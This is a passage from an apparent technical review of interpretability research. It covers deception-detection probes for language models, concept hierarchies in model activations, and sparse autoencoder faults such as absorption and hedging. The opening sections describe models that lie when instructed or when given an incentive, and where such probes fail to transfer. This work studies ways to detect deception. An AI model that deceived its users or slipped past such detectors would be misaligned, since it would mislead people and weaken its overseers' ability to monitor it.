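These results suggest that the probes learned something about particular types but overlap heavily. The matched probes for evasion, hoaxes and forgery scored between 0.989 and 0.999, but many other probes also did well on those datasets. When Natarajan and colleagues grouped the probes by how closely their scores correlated, six types, including evasion, exaggeration and white lies, formed one tight group. Nine others formed two looser groups, and counterfeiting was on its own. The control probes formed a separate group,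 which is some evidence that the others don't simply respond to any unusual instruction.

On ten existing deception datasets, the generic probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on a small validation set, reached 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 typed probes separately for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797. This last figure overestimates real performance because the researchers chose each probe on the same data they used to score it. In a fairer check, they chose the best probe on half of a dataset and tested it on the other half. It came first again in 45 per cent of cases, compared with about 6 per cent by chance.

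Probes trained directly on each existing dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so poor transfer was not due to a lack of signal. The generic probe scored only 0.374 on one dataset in which models face pressure to lie about facts they know. It also flagged harmless fiction and, in one example, a truthful answer from a model playing a company spokesperson. Fiction and role-play are useful near negatives because they often involve saying false things without deceiving anyone.

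The choice of instruction accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance across 2,000 probes, while the choice of factual statements accounted for only 2.5 per cent. Natarajan and colleagues infer that the probes detect an intention to deceive. But Noël found that wording alone can change a direction for evaluation awareness, so the variation here may reflect the wording of the instructions as well as the types of deception they describe.

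### Deception with and without an instruction

The training examples in the taxonomy study came from models instructed to deceive, but a model in ordinary use may deceive without being told to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two kinds of deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. For instructed deception, the prompt told the model to fabricate or omit something. For spontaneous deception, the prompt only gave the model an incentive to do so, and another language model judged whether the response was deceptive.

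Probes trained on spontaneous deception transferred better to instructed deception than the other way around. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on honest and deceptive responses) on instructed deception was 0.980, close to the 1.000 of probes trained on it. The best probes trained on instructed deception reached 0.893 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.934 for probes trained on it.

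The difference was much larger when the probes had to classify each response as a fabrication, an omission or an honest answer. The table gives the share of each type that they labelled correctly.

| Training → test | Fabrication | Omission | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed → instructed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous → instructed | 1.000 | 0.920 | 0.940 |
| Spontaneous → spontaneous | 0.925 | 0.771 | 0.945 |
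| Instructed → spontaneous | 0.164 | 0.393 | 0.995 |

Probes trained on instructed deception evidently labelled most spontaneous deception as honest. This would make sense if they relied partly on a signal for the instruction itself, which is missing when the model deceives spontaneously. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe trained to detect them also works in easier cases. The noisier labels may also have kept the probe from relying on details of the setting.

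The instructed and spontaneous directions had a cosine similarity of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with about 0.011 by chance, so they seem to share a component without being the same. When Luikham used directions to change the model's behaviour, the instructed ones generally worked better. Adding the instructed fabrication direction raised the average fabrication score on spontaneous prompts from 6.2 to 84.8 out of 100, whereas the spontaneous direction raised it to 45.9. For omission, though, the spontaneous direction had the larger effect on those prompts. The best directions for steering also came from a different token position than the best probes, so a direction's accuracy as a detector didn't reliably predict its effect on behaviour.

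These results come from one model and from scenarios that a language model wrote. But they show why researchers should run a held-out-kind test in both directions when they can. A researcher who had trained a probe only on instructed deception would have reported much weaker evidence of a shared feature.

### One general feature or many specific ones?

The transfer among the five types of truth and from spontaneous to instructed deception is evidence for a single general feature, while the results on sycophantic lies, counting and different types of deception are evidence for many specific ones. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) favours many specific features and rejects a single universal direction for deception. In its tests, single directions scored only 0.61 to 0.80, while combinations of about five scored above 0.90.

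A linear classifier that combines five directions takes a weighted sum of them, which is a single direction in the activation space. The equal-weight probe for four kinds of animal also defines a single direction. So researchers can agree that one direction separates all the examples and still disagree about whether the model has a general feature.

Ying and colleagues reply that the two sides need not conflict, because general and specific directions can coexist. A model could have A as well as separate units for dogs and cats, and a probe trained on dogs would probably use some of each. This mixture fits the partial transfer in most of these studies better than purely general or purely specific directions do. It also means that a failed transfer doesn't rule out a general direction, and a successful one doesn't rule out specific ones.

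Ying and colleagues have weaker evidence for the general end. They trained their joint probe on every domain where it succeeded, so the result shows that one direction can cover those domains, but not that it would extend to a new one. A stronger test would leave out each domain in turn, train on the rest, and test on the one left out. They cite a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues that comes closer. In that study, probes trained on one dataset lost about 25 per cent of their accuracy on other tasks, while training on more than 40 datasets gave robust transfer. Ying and colleagues warn that new types of deception may evade even a broadly trained probe.

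### How much of the class to hold out

A test that leaves out one kind may be too easy if close relatives of that kind remain in the training data. A probe trained on wolves and foxes might detect dogs without having learned anything about animals in general.

Research on brain scans shows how much this choice can matter. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI*, studied decoders that reconstruct the picture a person is looking at from a scan of their brain activity. In some experiments they removed a whole group of objects, such as animals, from the training data. In others they removed only a single category, such as giraffes. They then checked how often the reconstruction contained the right object, or at least something from the right group.

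| Removed from training | Right object: removed | Right object: included | Right group: removed | Right group: included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole group | 0.087 | 0.411 | 0.228 | 0.643 |
| Single category | 0.179 | 0.469 | 0.505 | 0.650 |

The decoder kept about 35 per cent of its success at producing something from the right group when the whole group was missing from training, and about 78 per cent when only one category was missing. The second figure is higher partly because the decoder could substitute a related object it had seen. The smaller training set doesn't explain the loss. For one person's scans, removing 1,934 pictures of animals cut the rate of correct animals from 0.462 to 0.015, while removing the same number of other pictures left it at 0.456.

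These decoders generate images instead of answering "yes" or "no", and the two rows cover different sets of objects, so the figures don't apply directly to probes. But the same precaution does. To support the claim that a probe detects animals in general, a researcher could hold out all the fish or all the birds instead of one breed of dog, and should report which related kinds remained in the training data.

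## How do language models encode a category and the class above it?

Researchers use held-out-kind tests to look indirectly for something the kinds of a class have in common. They have also looked for it more directly, by examining how a model arranges its vectors for a category and for the class above it.

### A common part and a distinguishing part

The label "animal" would have good support if each kind's vector had one part that all animals share and another that sets the kind apart. Suppose a model has these vectors:

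animal = (2, 0, 0), dog = (2, 1, 0), cat = (2, 0, 1), teapot = (0, 0, 0).

A word's "animal" reading is the inner product of its vector with the animal vector, calculated by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the products. The reading is 4 for dog and cat and 0 for teapot. The step from animal to dog is (0, 1, 0). Its inner product with the animal vector is 0, so the two are at right angles. Changing a dog into a cat adds (0, −1, 1) and leaves the animal reading at 4.

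If the dog vector were (3, 1, 0) instead, the animal reading would be 6 for dogs and 4 for cats. Moving from cat to dog would then also change the animal reading, so a researcher could not use that step to vary the kind while holding the class fixed.

### Right angles between a class and its kinds

Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, argue that language models should have the first arrangement. Their theory concerns the last step of the model's computation, where the model turns a vector λ(*x*) for the context *x* into probabilities for the next token *y*:

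P(*y* | *x*) ∝ exp(λ(*x*) · γ(*y*)).

Here γ(*y*) is the token's unembedding vector, which is the same in every context. In this theory, adding the vector for a concept to λ(*x*) should make the model more likely to express that concept and leave unrelated ones alone. Switching from "bird" to "fish" should change which animal the model names, but not how likely it is to name an animal at all. If ℓ_w is the vector for a class and ℓ_z the vector for one of its kinds, it follows that

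ℓ_w · (ℓ_z − ℓ_w) = 0.

The theory also describes a whole category as a polytope, a shape with flat sides. Its corners are the vectors for the kinds in the category, and the points inside it are mixtures of those vectors. Park and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the shape is a simplex, the simplest polytope with that number of corners, so three kinds form a triangle and four form a tetrahedron.

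To test these predictions, the researchers first whitened the unembedding vectors, shifting and rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. For each of 957 concepts from WordNet, the database of nouns used in the superclass tests, they then looked for a direction along which the vectors for the concept's words had a high average and little spread. They reported that the step from a class's vector to those of its kinds was nearly perpendicular to the class's own vector. They also compared the cosine similarities between concepts with distances in the WordNet hierarchy. The published version covers both Gemma and LLaMA-3.

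Lee and colleagues point out that the theory applies only to the last layer. The method also needs concepts that single tokens can express, which excludes "Babe Ruth" and properties like truthfulness. Even a perfect result would describe the model's vocabulary, not the activations that a probe reads halfway through a text about a dog.

### Nonsense categories pass too

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that these right angles appear almost everywhere. When they applied Park's code to words for emotions, the directions for joy and sadness were close to perpendicular, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. They found much the same pattern for categories of about a hundred random objects each, and even for animals when they replaced the model's unembedding vectors with random ones.

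Near-right angles are unsurprising partly because the vectors have so many dimensions. Two random directions in *n* dimensions have an average cosine of 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√*n*. In the Gemma model that Park used, *n* is 2,048, so the standard deviation is about 0.02. Whitening pushes vectors further towards right angles. The simplices are also unsurprising, because a random point in so many dimensions almost never falls inside the shape formed by a few others. Simplices have other known causes too. According to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), earlier theoretical work found that categories converge to the corners of a simplex in the final layer of networks trained to classify.

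Golechha and colleagues illustrate the objection with a vocabulary of six letters whose vectors are all at right angles to one another. The letters a, b and c are labelled "bleggs" and the other three "rubes". These categories are meaningless, but they satisfy Park's equations if the vector for a class is the average of its members' vectors.

The same thing happens in the earlier model with four narrow units and no animal unit. The dog vector is (1, 0, 0, 0), and the average of the four kinds is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). Subtracting the average from the dog vector gives (¾, −¼, −¼, −¼). The inner product of this difference with the average is 3/16 − 3/16 = 0, so the model passes the test even though it represents the class only as four separate kinds.

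The similarity between kinds is a better guide. The cosine similarity of dog and cat is 0.8 in the first example, because they share the animal part, and 0 in the four-unit model. A researcher could also average the vectors for dogs, cats and birds and apply the result to fish, as in a held-out-kind test. The fish reading would be 4 in the first example, if the fish vector had the same animal part, and 0 in the four-unit model.

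Park replied on the forum LessWrong that the original experiments had lacked sufficient baselines and that a revised version of the paper included them. When the researchers paired each kind with a random parent instead of its real one, the right angles disappeared. Lee and colleagues consider this contrast largely trivial. If a kind's vector *c* and a random parent's vector *r* both have length 1 and are unrelated, then *c* · *r* is about 0, so

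(*c* − *r*) · *r* ≈ 0 − 1 = −1.

The cosine is then about −0.71. A random parent fails the test because it is unrelated to the kind, and any overlap between the two vectors would improve the result. A real parent and its kind will inevitably overlap somewhat, because both vectors are estimated from many of the same words.

Park also added a baseline that shuffles the unembedding vectors, so that each word gets another word's vector. This is a more relevant control for the nonsense categories because it keeps the hierarchy's structure but breaks its connection with meaning.

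### A hierarchy from the company words keep

Better evidence that the hierarchy is real comes from a paper that explains it without appealing to what the model needs. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, start from how often two words appear near each other. Let P_i be the frequency of word *i* and P_ij the probability that *i* and *j* occur together. They use the score

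M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½(P_ij + P_i P_j)],

which is positive if the words occur together more often than chance would predict. On average, this score falls as the distance between two words in WordNet grows. "Tree" and "plant", for example, occur together more often than "tree" and "organism".

This is enough to produce a hierarchy in word2vec, an older method that learns one fixed vector for each word from such statistics. For a small hierarchy of organisms, Nava and Wyart fitted the curve 1.967e^(−1.235*d*), where *d* is the number of steps between two words. Among the words "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish", the two plants are two steps apart, as are the two animals, and each plant is four steps from each animal. The curve gives a score of 1.967 for a word with itself, 0.166 for two words in the same group and 0.014 for a plant and an animal.

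The word vectors should then vary most along directions that fit this pattern, and each direction's eigenvalue gives its strength. The eigenvalue is 1.967 + 0.166 − 2 × 0.014 = 2.11 for the split between plants and animals, and 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80 for the split between bird and fish. Both figures leave out the words higher up the tree. The broad distinction is therefore stronger than the fine one, and Nava and Wyart prove a general version of this result for regular binary trees.

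The predicted order appeared in both word2vec and the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B. Across many trees sampled from WordNet, the main directions in both matched the theory much better than they did with shuffled words. Golechha's objection therefore doesn't rule out the hierarchy, because if high dimensionality alone explained the match, the shuffled words would have matched equally well.

The researchers then applied Park's test to vectors built only from the fitted co-occurrence curve. The step from parent to child was again at nearly a right angle to the parent, and random parents again failed the test. A model could therefore acquire these right angles just because words for related things tend to appear together, so they are not evidence that it has a special mechanism for hierarchies.

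This weakens one argument for a feature claim but doesn't refute the claim. A direction that arose from word statistics can still distinguish animals from plants, and the model can use it. Nava and Wyart say the hierarchical geometry is real and may be useful. But according to some theories, a signal's content depends on its function, in which case its origin could affect what it represents.

The result also suggests that a direction labelled "animal", if learned from co-occurrence, might instead indicate words typical of writing about animals, whether or not they name one. "Leash" and "kennel" often appear near "dog", so they would be good near negatives for testing a unit labelled "animal". The theory covers only fixed word vectors. Nava and Wyart left out words with several meanings, and they do not explain how a transformer learns to handle context.

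### From a child to its parent

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) looked instead at the middle layers, where the model has already combined the words of a name such as "Babe Ruth". They call a narrower item the child and the class directly above it the parent. For example, Japan is a child of Eastern Asia, which is a child of Asia.

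They tested whether a linear map can take the activations *s* for a child to those for its parent:

R(*s*) = *Ws* + *b*.

The matrix *W* describes how small changes in the child's activations change the parent's activations at a later layer, averaged over eight examples. For Llama 3.1 8B, the map runs from layer 12 to layer 21. The researchers fitted a separate map for each step of the hierarchy in each subject area, so the map from countries to regions differs from the one from regions to continents.

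They then ran each map backwards to turn the activations for a parent, such as "Japan", into a direction at the child's layer that should mark everything in Japan. To classify a new child, they chose the parent whose direction had the largest inner product with the child's activations.

The five subject areas were locations, research topics, persons, organizations and organisms. Locations differ from the rest because a city is part of a country rather than a kind of country, but being in Japan still entails being in Asia. The researchers kept only the pairs for which the model chose the right parent in a multiple-choice question. For Llama 3.1 8B, this left 25,037 of 27,971 items at the lowest level of locations but only 1,959 of 4,464 research topics. The results therefore describe only how the model encodes the pairs it answered correctly.

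To test whether the maps generalise, Sakata and colleagues split each hierarchy at its top level. For locations, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested on Asia and Africa. This is stricter than holding out a few cities from every country. It differs from a held-out-kind test for "animal" because it measures whether the relation between child and parent carries over to a new branch, and the direction for a new parent comes from that parent's own activations.

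They compared the maps with a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier. It cannot predict labels it has never seen, so they gave it some of the test data during training. The linear maps still did better in every area. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the levels of each hierarchy.

| Area | Accuracy: linear map | Accuracy: classifier | Interventions: linear map | Interventions: classifier |
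|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Persons | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Organizations | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.28 |

The intervention columns show how often the researchers could change the model's answer. For the prompt "Paris is part of", for example, they subtracted the direction for France from the activations for "Paris" at every layer and added the direction for Germany. An intervention succeeded if the model then gave Germany a higher probability than France. The researchers got the model to favor Japan over India for the city of Silvassa and soccer over baseball for Hank Aaron, but not tennis over basketball for LeBron James.

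These successes are evidence that the directions affect the model's output. Neither Park's geometry nor a probe's accuracy can provide such evidence. But the score compares only the old parent with the new one. It doesn't measure whether moving Silvassa from India to Japan also moves it to Eastern Asia and keeps it in Asia, as it should.

A parent category can also be easy to decode but hard to change. On the items that all four models answered correctly, accuracy for organisms in Qwen3 14B was 0.80, but only 12 per cent of interventions succeeded. Sakata and colleagues suggest that what drives this model's predictions may not be linearly encoded. Model size didn't simply explain the differences, since Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest of the four, had some of the best results.

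### How much is common to different hierarchies?

Sakata and colleagues also varied how many dimensions the backward map could use. The combined results for accuracy and interventions were best with roughly 150 to 250 of the 3,072 to 5,120 dimensions in the models' activations. So the hierarchy occupies a small part of the space, but much more than the single direction a linear probe finds.

Maps trained in one subject area often stayed fairly accurate in another, but interventions using them became much less effective. For some pairs of areas, the interventions almost never worked. The parts of the activations that the maps relied on also overlapped less between areas than within one. The directions that could change the model's answers were mostly specific to an area, but a researcher who measured only accuracy might have concluded that the model encodes parent classes in one general way.

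The hierarchies nevertheless seem to have a similar shape. The researchers compared how the points in each area cluster and form loops as points further and further apart are joined. On this measure, the average distance between two areas was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between one of these areas and nouns from text without a hierarchy. However, some of the difference may be due to processing, because the vectors for the hierarchies had gone through the backward map, while those for the other nouns came straight from the model.

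### Right about one level and wrong about the other

The errors matter most for choosing between a narrow label and a broad one. Sakata and colleagues report that their method placed the Chinese city of Leping in India, but correctly gave Eastern Asia and Asia at the next two levels. It made the opposite mistake with the dolphin, correctly placing it in Cetacea, the group of whales and dolphins, but then among fish instead of mammals.

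Each set of answers is inconsistent, since India is not in Eastern Asia and no cetacean is a fish. The method allows such combinations because it chooses a parent separately at each level, and the directions need not reflect the entailment between the labels. Decoding one level correctly therefore doesn't guarantee a correct answer at the other.

The model chose the right parents in the multiple-choice questions, so these errors are failures of the linear readout, not gaps in the model's knowledge. Each map was trained on pairs from neighbouring levels, so the later steps in the Leping case may have started from the activations for "China" instead of "Leping". If so, the case is weaker evidence than it looks. A correct answer is also more likely by chance at a broad level, since the location data have 263 items at the country level but only 22 regions and five continents. The researchers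 therefore correct for chance when they compare levels.

### Classes as bundles of attributes

Perhaps "animal" has no vector of its own, and the model builds the class out of attributes. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, criticises Park's account for treating a category as a set of members and ignoring the attributes that they share. On Xiong's account, an attribute *m* has a direction *d*_m and a threshold τ_m, and something with the vector *v* has the attribute if

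*v* · *d*_m ≥ τ_m.

This condition cuts the space in two, and a concept is the region where all its conditions hold. If "bird" requires having feathers and laying eggs, "eagle" might also require hunting. The narrower concept has more conditions and so a smaller region, much like a species under its genus in traditional logic. Two concepts also have a "join", the narrowest class that covers both, and a "meet", the region they share. Together these relations form a lattice.

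Xiong scores how far concept A falls under concept B by checking whether A has the attributes that are prominent in B:

Inclusion(A in B) = Σ φ(B_m) σ(A_m) / Σ φ(B_m).

A_m and B_m are the strengths of attribute *m* in the two concepts, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) and φ(*x*) = log(1 + e^*x*). Suppose the only attributes are breathing and barking, with strengths of (1, 0) for "animal" and (0.71, 0.71) for "dog". The score is 0.67 for dogs as animals and 0.62 for animals as dogs, which is the right order but a small margin.

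Xiong tested five parts of WordNet using average last-layer activations for the names of things. In Llama 3.1 8B, single directions recovered the attributes of animals with an F1 score of 82.5 per cent, compared with 45.3 per cent for random directions. Predictions of which concept falls under which scored 77.1 per cent for animals, compared with 66.7 per cent for a simpler method based on averages. For events, the scores were 68.3 and 59.1 per cent. Larger models improved more on abstract subjects than on physical ones.

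These results are stronger evidence for the attribute directions than for the full lattice. GPT-4o chose the attributes and decided which things have them, so the "correct" answers come from another language model. The meets are also doubtful. Nothing is both a horse and a zebra, so the meet of "horse" and "zebra" should be empty, but the top results include "pony", "stallion" and "foal", which are words for horses.

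If Xiong is right, a probe for "animal" may succeed by combining signals for several attributes, and it could fail on an animal that lacks the usual ones. This might explain the dolphin error. In Xiong's animal data, the directions for swimming in water and living in the sea lie close together, and dolphins share both attributes with many fish. A readout that relied heavily on those two directions could classify the dolphin as a fish even if another direction correctly marked it as a cetacean.

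## Why can a unit for a broad class miss members of that class?

Even if a model has a direction for "animal", a sparse autoencoder trained on its activations may not produce a latent that fires on every animal. Training penalises the use of latents, and the autoencoder can use one fewer on dogs if its "dog" latent also includes the "animal" direction. The "animal" latent may then fire on cats, birds and fish but not on dogs.

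### One latent is cheaper than two

Suppose a model adds a direction *a* to its activations for any text about an animal, and also adds a direction *d* if the animal is a dog. Both directions have length 1, and they are at right angles. The activations for a dog text are *a* + *d*. An autoencoder could have one latent that adds *a* and another that adds *d*. On a dog text, both latents would fire with strength 1 and rebuild the activations perfectly, with a penalty of 2λ.

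The dog latent could instead add *a* + *d* by itself while the animal latent is inactive. The reconstruction is still perfect, and the penalty is only λ. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this fault absorption because the narrower latent absorbs the direction of the broader one.

They also proved that the penalty pushes training towards it. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. On a dog text, the animal latent fires with strength 1 − δ and the dog latent adds *d* + δ*a*, so the total is

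(1 − δ)*a* + (*d* + δ*a*) = *a* + *d*,

whatever δ is. If a share *p* of the texts are about dogs and a share *q* about other animals, the average penalty is

λ[*p*(2 − δ) + *q*],

which falls steadily as δ rises. In the thousand texts, *p* is 0.1 and *q* is 0.3, so full absorption lowers the penalty from 0.5λ to 0.4λ. The animal latent then fires on 300 of the 400 animal texts. Its precision for "animal" is still 1, but its recall is 0.75.

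The proof assumes that the dog latent's direction can grow longer without increasing the penalty. Some autoencoders fix the length of every direction at 1. In those, the dog latent has to fire with strength √2, so the penalty on a dog text is 1.41λ, which is still less than 2λ.

Absorption does not make the reconstruction less accurate, because every dog is an animal. If some dogs were not animals, the dog latent would wrongly add *a* for those dogs, and the reconstruction would get worse.

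Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect by training a small autoencoder on artificial data. The data had four features, each with its own direction in a 50-dimensional space. One feature occurred in 25 per cent of the inputs and the others in 5 per cent each. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder learned one latent for each. The researchers then made one of the rarer features occur only with the common one. The latent for the common feature stopped firing whenever the rarer feature was present, and the latent for the rarer feature added both features' directions to the reconstruction. The other two latents stayed accurate.

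Absorption can also be partial. When the common feature varied in strength, its latent still fired alongside the rarer feature, but typically at about 0.2 instead of 1. When the rarer feature occurred alone 5 per cent of the time, its activation was 0.67. Absorption also appeared in a type of autoencoder that limits how many latents can be active instead of using a penalty, since absorption frees a place for another latent.

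### The letter S and the word "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real models using an easily checked property, the first letter of a word. Being the word "short" entails starting with S, just as being a dog entails being an animal. They prompted Gemma 2 2B for the first letters of words and trained linear probes on its activations. They then looked for matching latents in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of autoencoders. The matching latents never did as well as the probes.

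One latent seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". A latent for variants of the word "short" fired instead. This second latent's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the second latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

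When the researchers set the "short" latent to zero, the model's preference for the answer "S" dropped sharply. No other latent had a comparable effect. Setting the latent to zero made no significant difference once they had removed the part of it that lay along the probe's direction. The model therefore used the information that "short" starts with S, even though the apparent S latent was inactive.

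Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested on a language model, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider autoencoders, which have more latents, and in sparser ones, which use fewer latents per token. Using more latents per token doesn't fully solve the problem, because the first-letter latents in those autoencoders tended to have high recall but low precision.

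Their count is probably too low. It includes a case only if none of the main latents activates and a single other latent has by far the largest effect on the answer. It also can't cover layers after 17 in Gemma, because by then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it will answer. Spelling is an unusual subject, though, so the rates may differ for classes like "animal".

### Splitting, absorption and hedging

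Absorption is easy to confuse with splitting, in which several narrower latents replace a broader one. In one Gemma Scope autoencoder, Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for words starting with "L" and "l". They detect splitting by adding latents to a probe one at a time. For this letter, the second latent raised the probe's F1 score by about 0.08, while later ones added less than 0.01 each. Such splitting may do little harm, since the two latents are easy to find and together cover the class.

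*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) treats absorption as a special case of splitting in which one of the new categories is "none of the others". If dogs get their own latent, the animal latent becomes one for animals other than dogs. If cats, birds and fish get theirs too, the animal latent has nothing left to represent.

A third fault occurs when the autoencoder has too few latents. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, showed that a latent then mixes in part of a related feature that has no latent of its own, which they call hedging. Suppose an autoencoder has only one latent for the thousand texts. If its direction is *a*, it reconstructs the texts about other animals perfectly but misses *d* on every dog text, so its average squared error is 0.1. If its direction is proportional to *a* + 0.3*d*, it makes a small error on every animal text, but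 the average falls to 0.07.

That latent fires about 30 per cent more strongly on dogs than on other animals, so a label based only on its most active examples would be too narrow.

| Fault | What happens to an "animal" latent | Cause | Worse in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Latents for narrower categories replace it | Pressure to use few latents | Wide or very sparse autoencoders |
| Absorption | It stops firing on kinds that have their own latents | Pressure to use few latents | Wide or very sparse autoencoders |
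| Hedging | It mixes in directions for particular kinds | Pressure to reduce reconstruction error | Narrow autoencoders |

To measure hedging in real models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder, continued training, and checked how far the old latents had moved along the directions of the new ones. Every autoencoder they tested, from 128 to 65,536 latents wide, showed some hedging, but it was much worse at widths of 4,096 and below. A researcher who makes an autoencoder narrower to avoid absorption is therefore likely to get more hedging. In one case, the researchers added a single latent, which came to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most was for "rel", an attribute that web pages use to link style sheets and other files.

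### When one direction replaces the kinds

An autoencoder can also use fewer latents in the opposite way, by keeping one for the class and dropping those for the kinds. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, call this absorption too, but they acknowledge that their theorem doesn't predict the gaps that Chanin's group found. They wanted to work out when a single direction for the class becomes more efficient.

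In their model, the direction for each kind is a shared direction of length 1 plus a distinguishing part of length α. An input contains *k* kinds at once. A text about a dog, a cat and a fish has *k* = 3, however many kinds of animal there are. Each active latent costs λ, no matter how strongly it fires. With a latent for each kind, the reconstruction is perfect and the cost is λ*k*. With one latent for the class, the cost is λ plus an error of α²*k* for the missing distinguishing parts. The single latent is cheaper when λ is above

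λ_c = α²*k* / (*k* − 1).

The table gives this threshold for α = 0.5, along with the two costs when λ is 0.4.

| Kinds present (*k*) | Threshold λ_c | Cost with a latent for each kind | Cost with one class latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 1.2 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 0.278 | 4.0 | 2.9 |

At this penalty, separate latents give a lower loss for two kinds, and a single class latent gives a lower loss for three or more. The formula has no threshold for *k* = 1, because replacing one latent with another has no benefit and loses the distinguishing part. It therefore doesn't apply to texts that are each about one kind of animal.

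In simulations, the switch occurred within 15 per cent of the predicted threshold in all 30 settings. But the simulations evaluated the same two strategies as the algebra, so they mainly confirm the algebra. Trained autoencoders switched close to the predicted threshold in 12 of 16 settings.

Zhang and colleagues then tested public autoencoders for Pythia-160m, a small language model, on families of nouns from WordNet. They measured how much more closely the autoencoder's directions matched the class than they matched its kinds. This difference should be smaller for families with a higher estimated threshold. On 50 families, the correlation between the difference and the threshold was −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11, after allowing for family size. On new families, it was −0.61 and −0.91. Random groups of words did not reproduce these results.

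However, the researchers developed these measures after their preregistered test failed. That test required a correlation of −0.6 or lower and gave +0.41. Their threshold estimates also use the number of kinds in a family, but the theorem requires the number present in an input. *HiPACE* is a single preprint from September 2026, and its main results come from one small model. The formula describes the trade-off clearly, but it needs much more testing before anyone uses it to predict which latents an autoencoder will learn.

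### Making the broad latents work alone

One remedy is to make the broad latents useful without the narrow ones. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) do this in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* by training several nested autoencoders. In their main experiment, the smallest autoencoder uses the first 2,048 latents, the next uses the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. Each must reconstruct the activations using only its own latents, and training minimises the sum of their reconstruction errors.

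A broad latent that fails to fire on a member of its class therefore increases the error. Suppose the animal latent is in the smallest set and the dog latent is not. If the animal latent does not fire on a dog text, the smallest set rebuilds none of *a* + *d*, and the squared error is 2. If it fires, the error is only 1.

Bussmann and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary autoencoder with 300 latents had a general latent that fired on words such as "she" and "girl" and on the names "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, each name had its own latent, and the general latent did not fire on either name. A nested autoencoder with 25,000 latents also had a latent for each name, but its general latent still fired on both.

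On the first-letter test in Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active latents per token, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the nested autoencoder and 0.49 for an ordinary one. The nested autoencoter typically needed one latent per letter, while the ordinary one needed three. But the nested autoencoder accounted for slightly less of the variance in the activations (70 per cent, compared with 72 per cent) and took about 50 per cent longer to train.

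Nesting also makes hedging worse, because the smallest sets are narrow autoencoders. Hedging adds some of the dog direction to the animal latent's encoder, whereas absorption subtracts some, so the two can partly cancel. In their work on hedging, Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two effects by giving the smaller sets less weight in training. This worked almost perfectly on artificial data. On Gemma, a moderate reduction improved several measures, but hedging and absorption both remained. They suspect that no single weighting suits every feature.

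*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also concludes that nesting leaves some faults unfixed. *C²R* (2026) attributes splitting and absorption to a penalty that is applied to each input separately, and instead of nesting, it adds a term that rewards consistency across inputs. The paper reports much less splitting and absorption, with no loss of reconstruction quality.

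### Does the parent fire whenever the child does?

A nested autoencoder doesn't specify which narrow latent belongs under which broad one. To pair them up, researchers often calculate how often the broad latent fires when the narrow one does. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, call this activation coverage and argue that high coverage is necessary but not sufficient for a parent-child relation.

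One of their counterexamples is a latent that fires on about 20 per cent of all tokens and has no apparent meaning. It has perfect coverage of many narrower latents just because it fires so often. Another latent responds mainly to words about time, such as "today" and "morning". By coverage, its children include a latent for political words such as "Republican", because the time latent fires weakly on those words too. Coverage between latents corresponds to one-way entailment between labels, which is also too weak to show that two properties are related in any interesting way.

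Cao and colleagues therefore add a second condition. They train a probe to detect when the child latent fires and treat the direction of its weights, *v*, as the child's true direction. The score for a pair is the smaller of

*v* · *d*_child  and  *v* · *d*_parent,

where the two *d*s are the directions that the latents add. If *v* for "dog" is (0.71, 0.71), with the first entry for "animal" and the second for what distinguishes dogs, then a parent direction of (1, 0) scores 0.71. A latent whose direction has nothing in common with *v* scores 0, however often it fires.

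The two conditions detect different problems. If a dog latent has absorbed the animal direction, the pair still passes the second condition because the directions overlap, but it fails on coverage because the animal latent does not activate on dogs. Searching an ordinary autoencoder by coverage alone would therefore miss the pairs that absorption affects.

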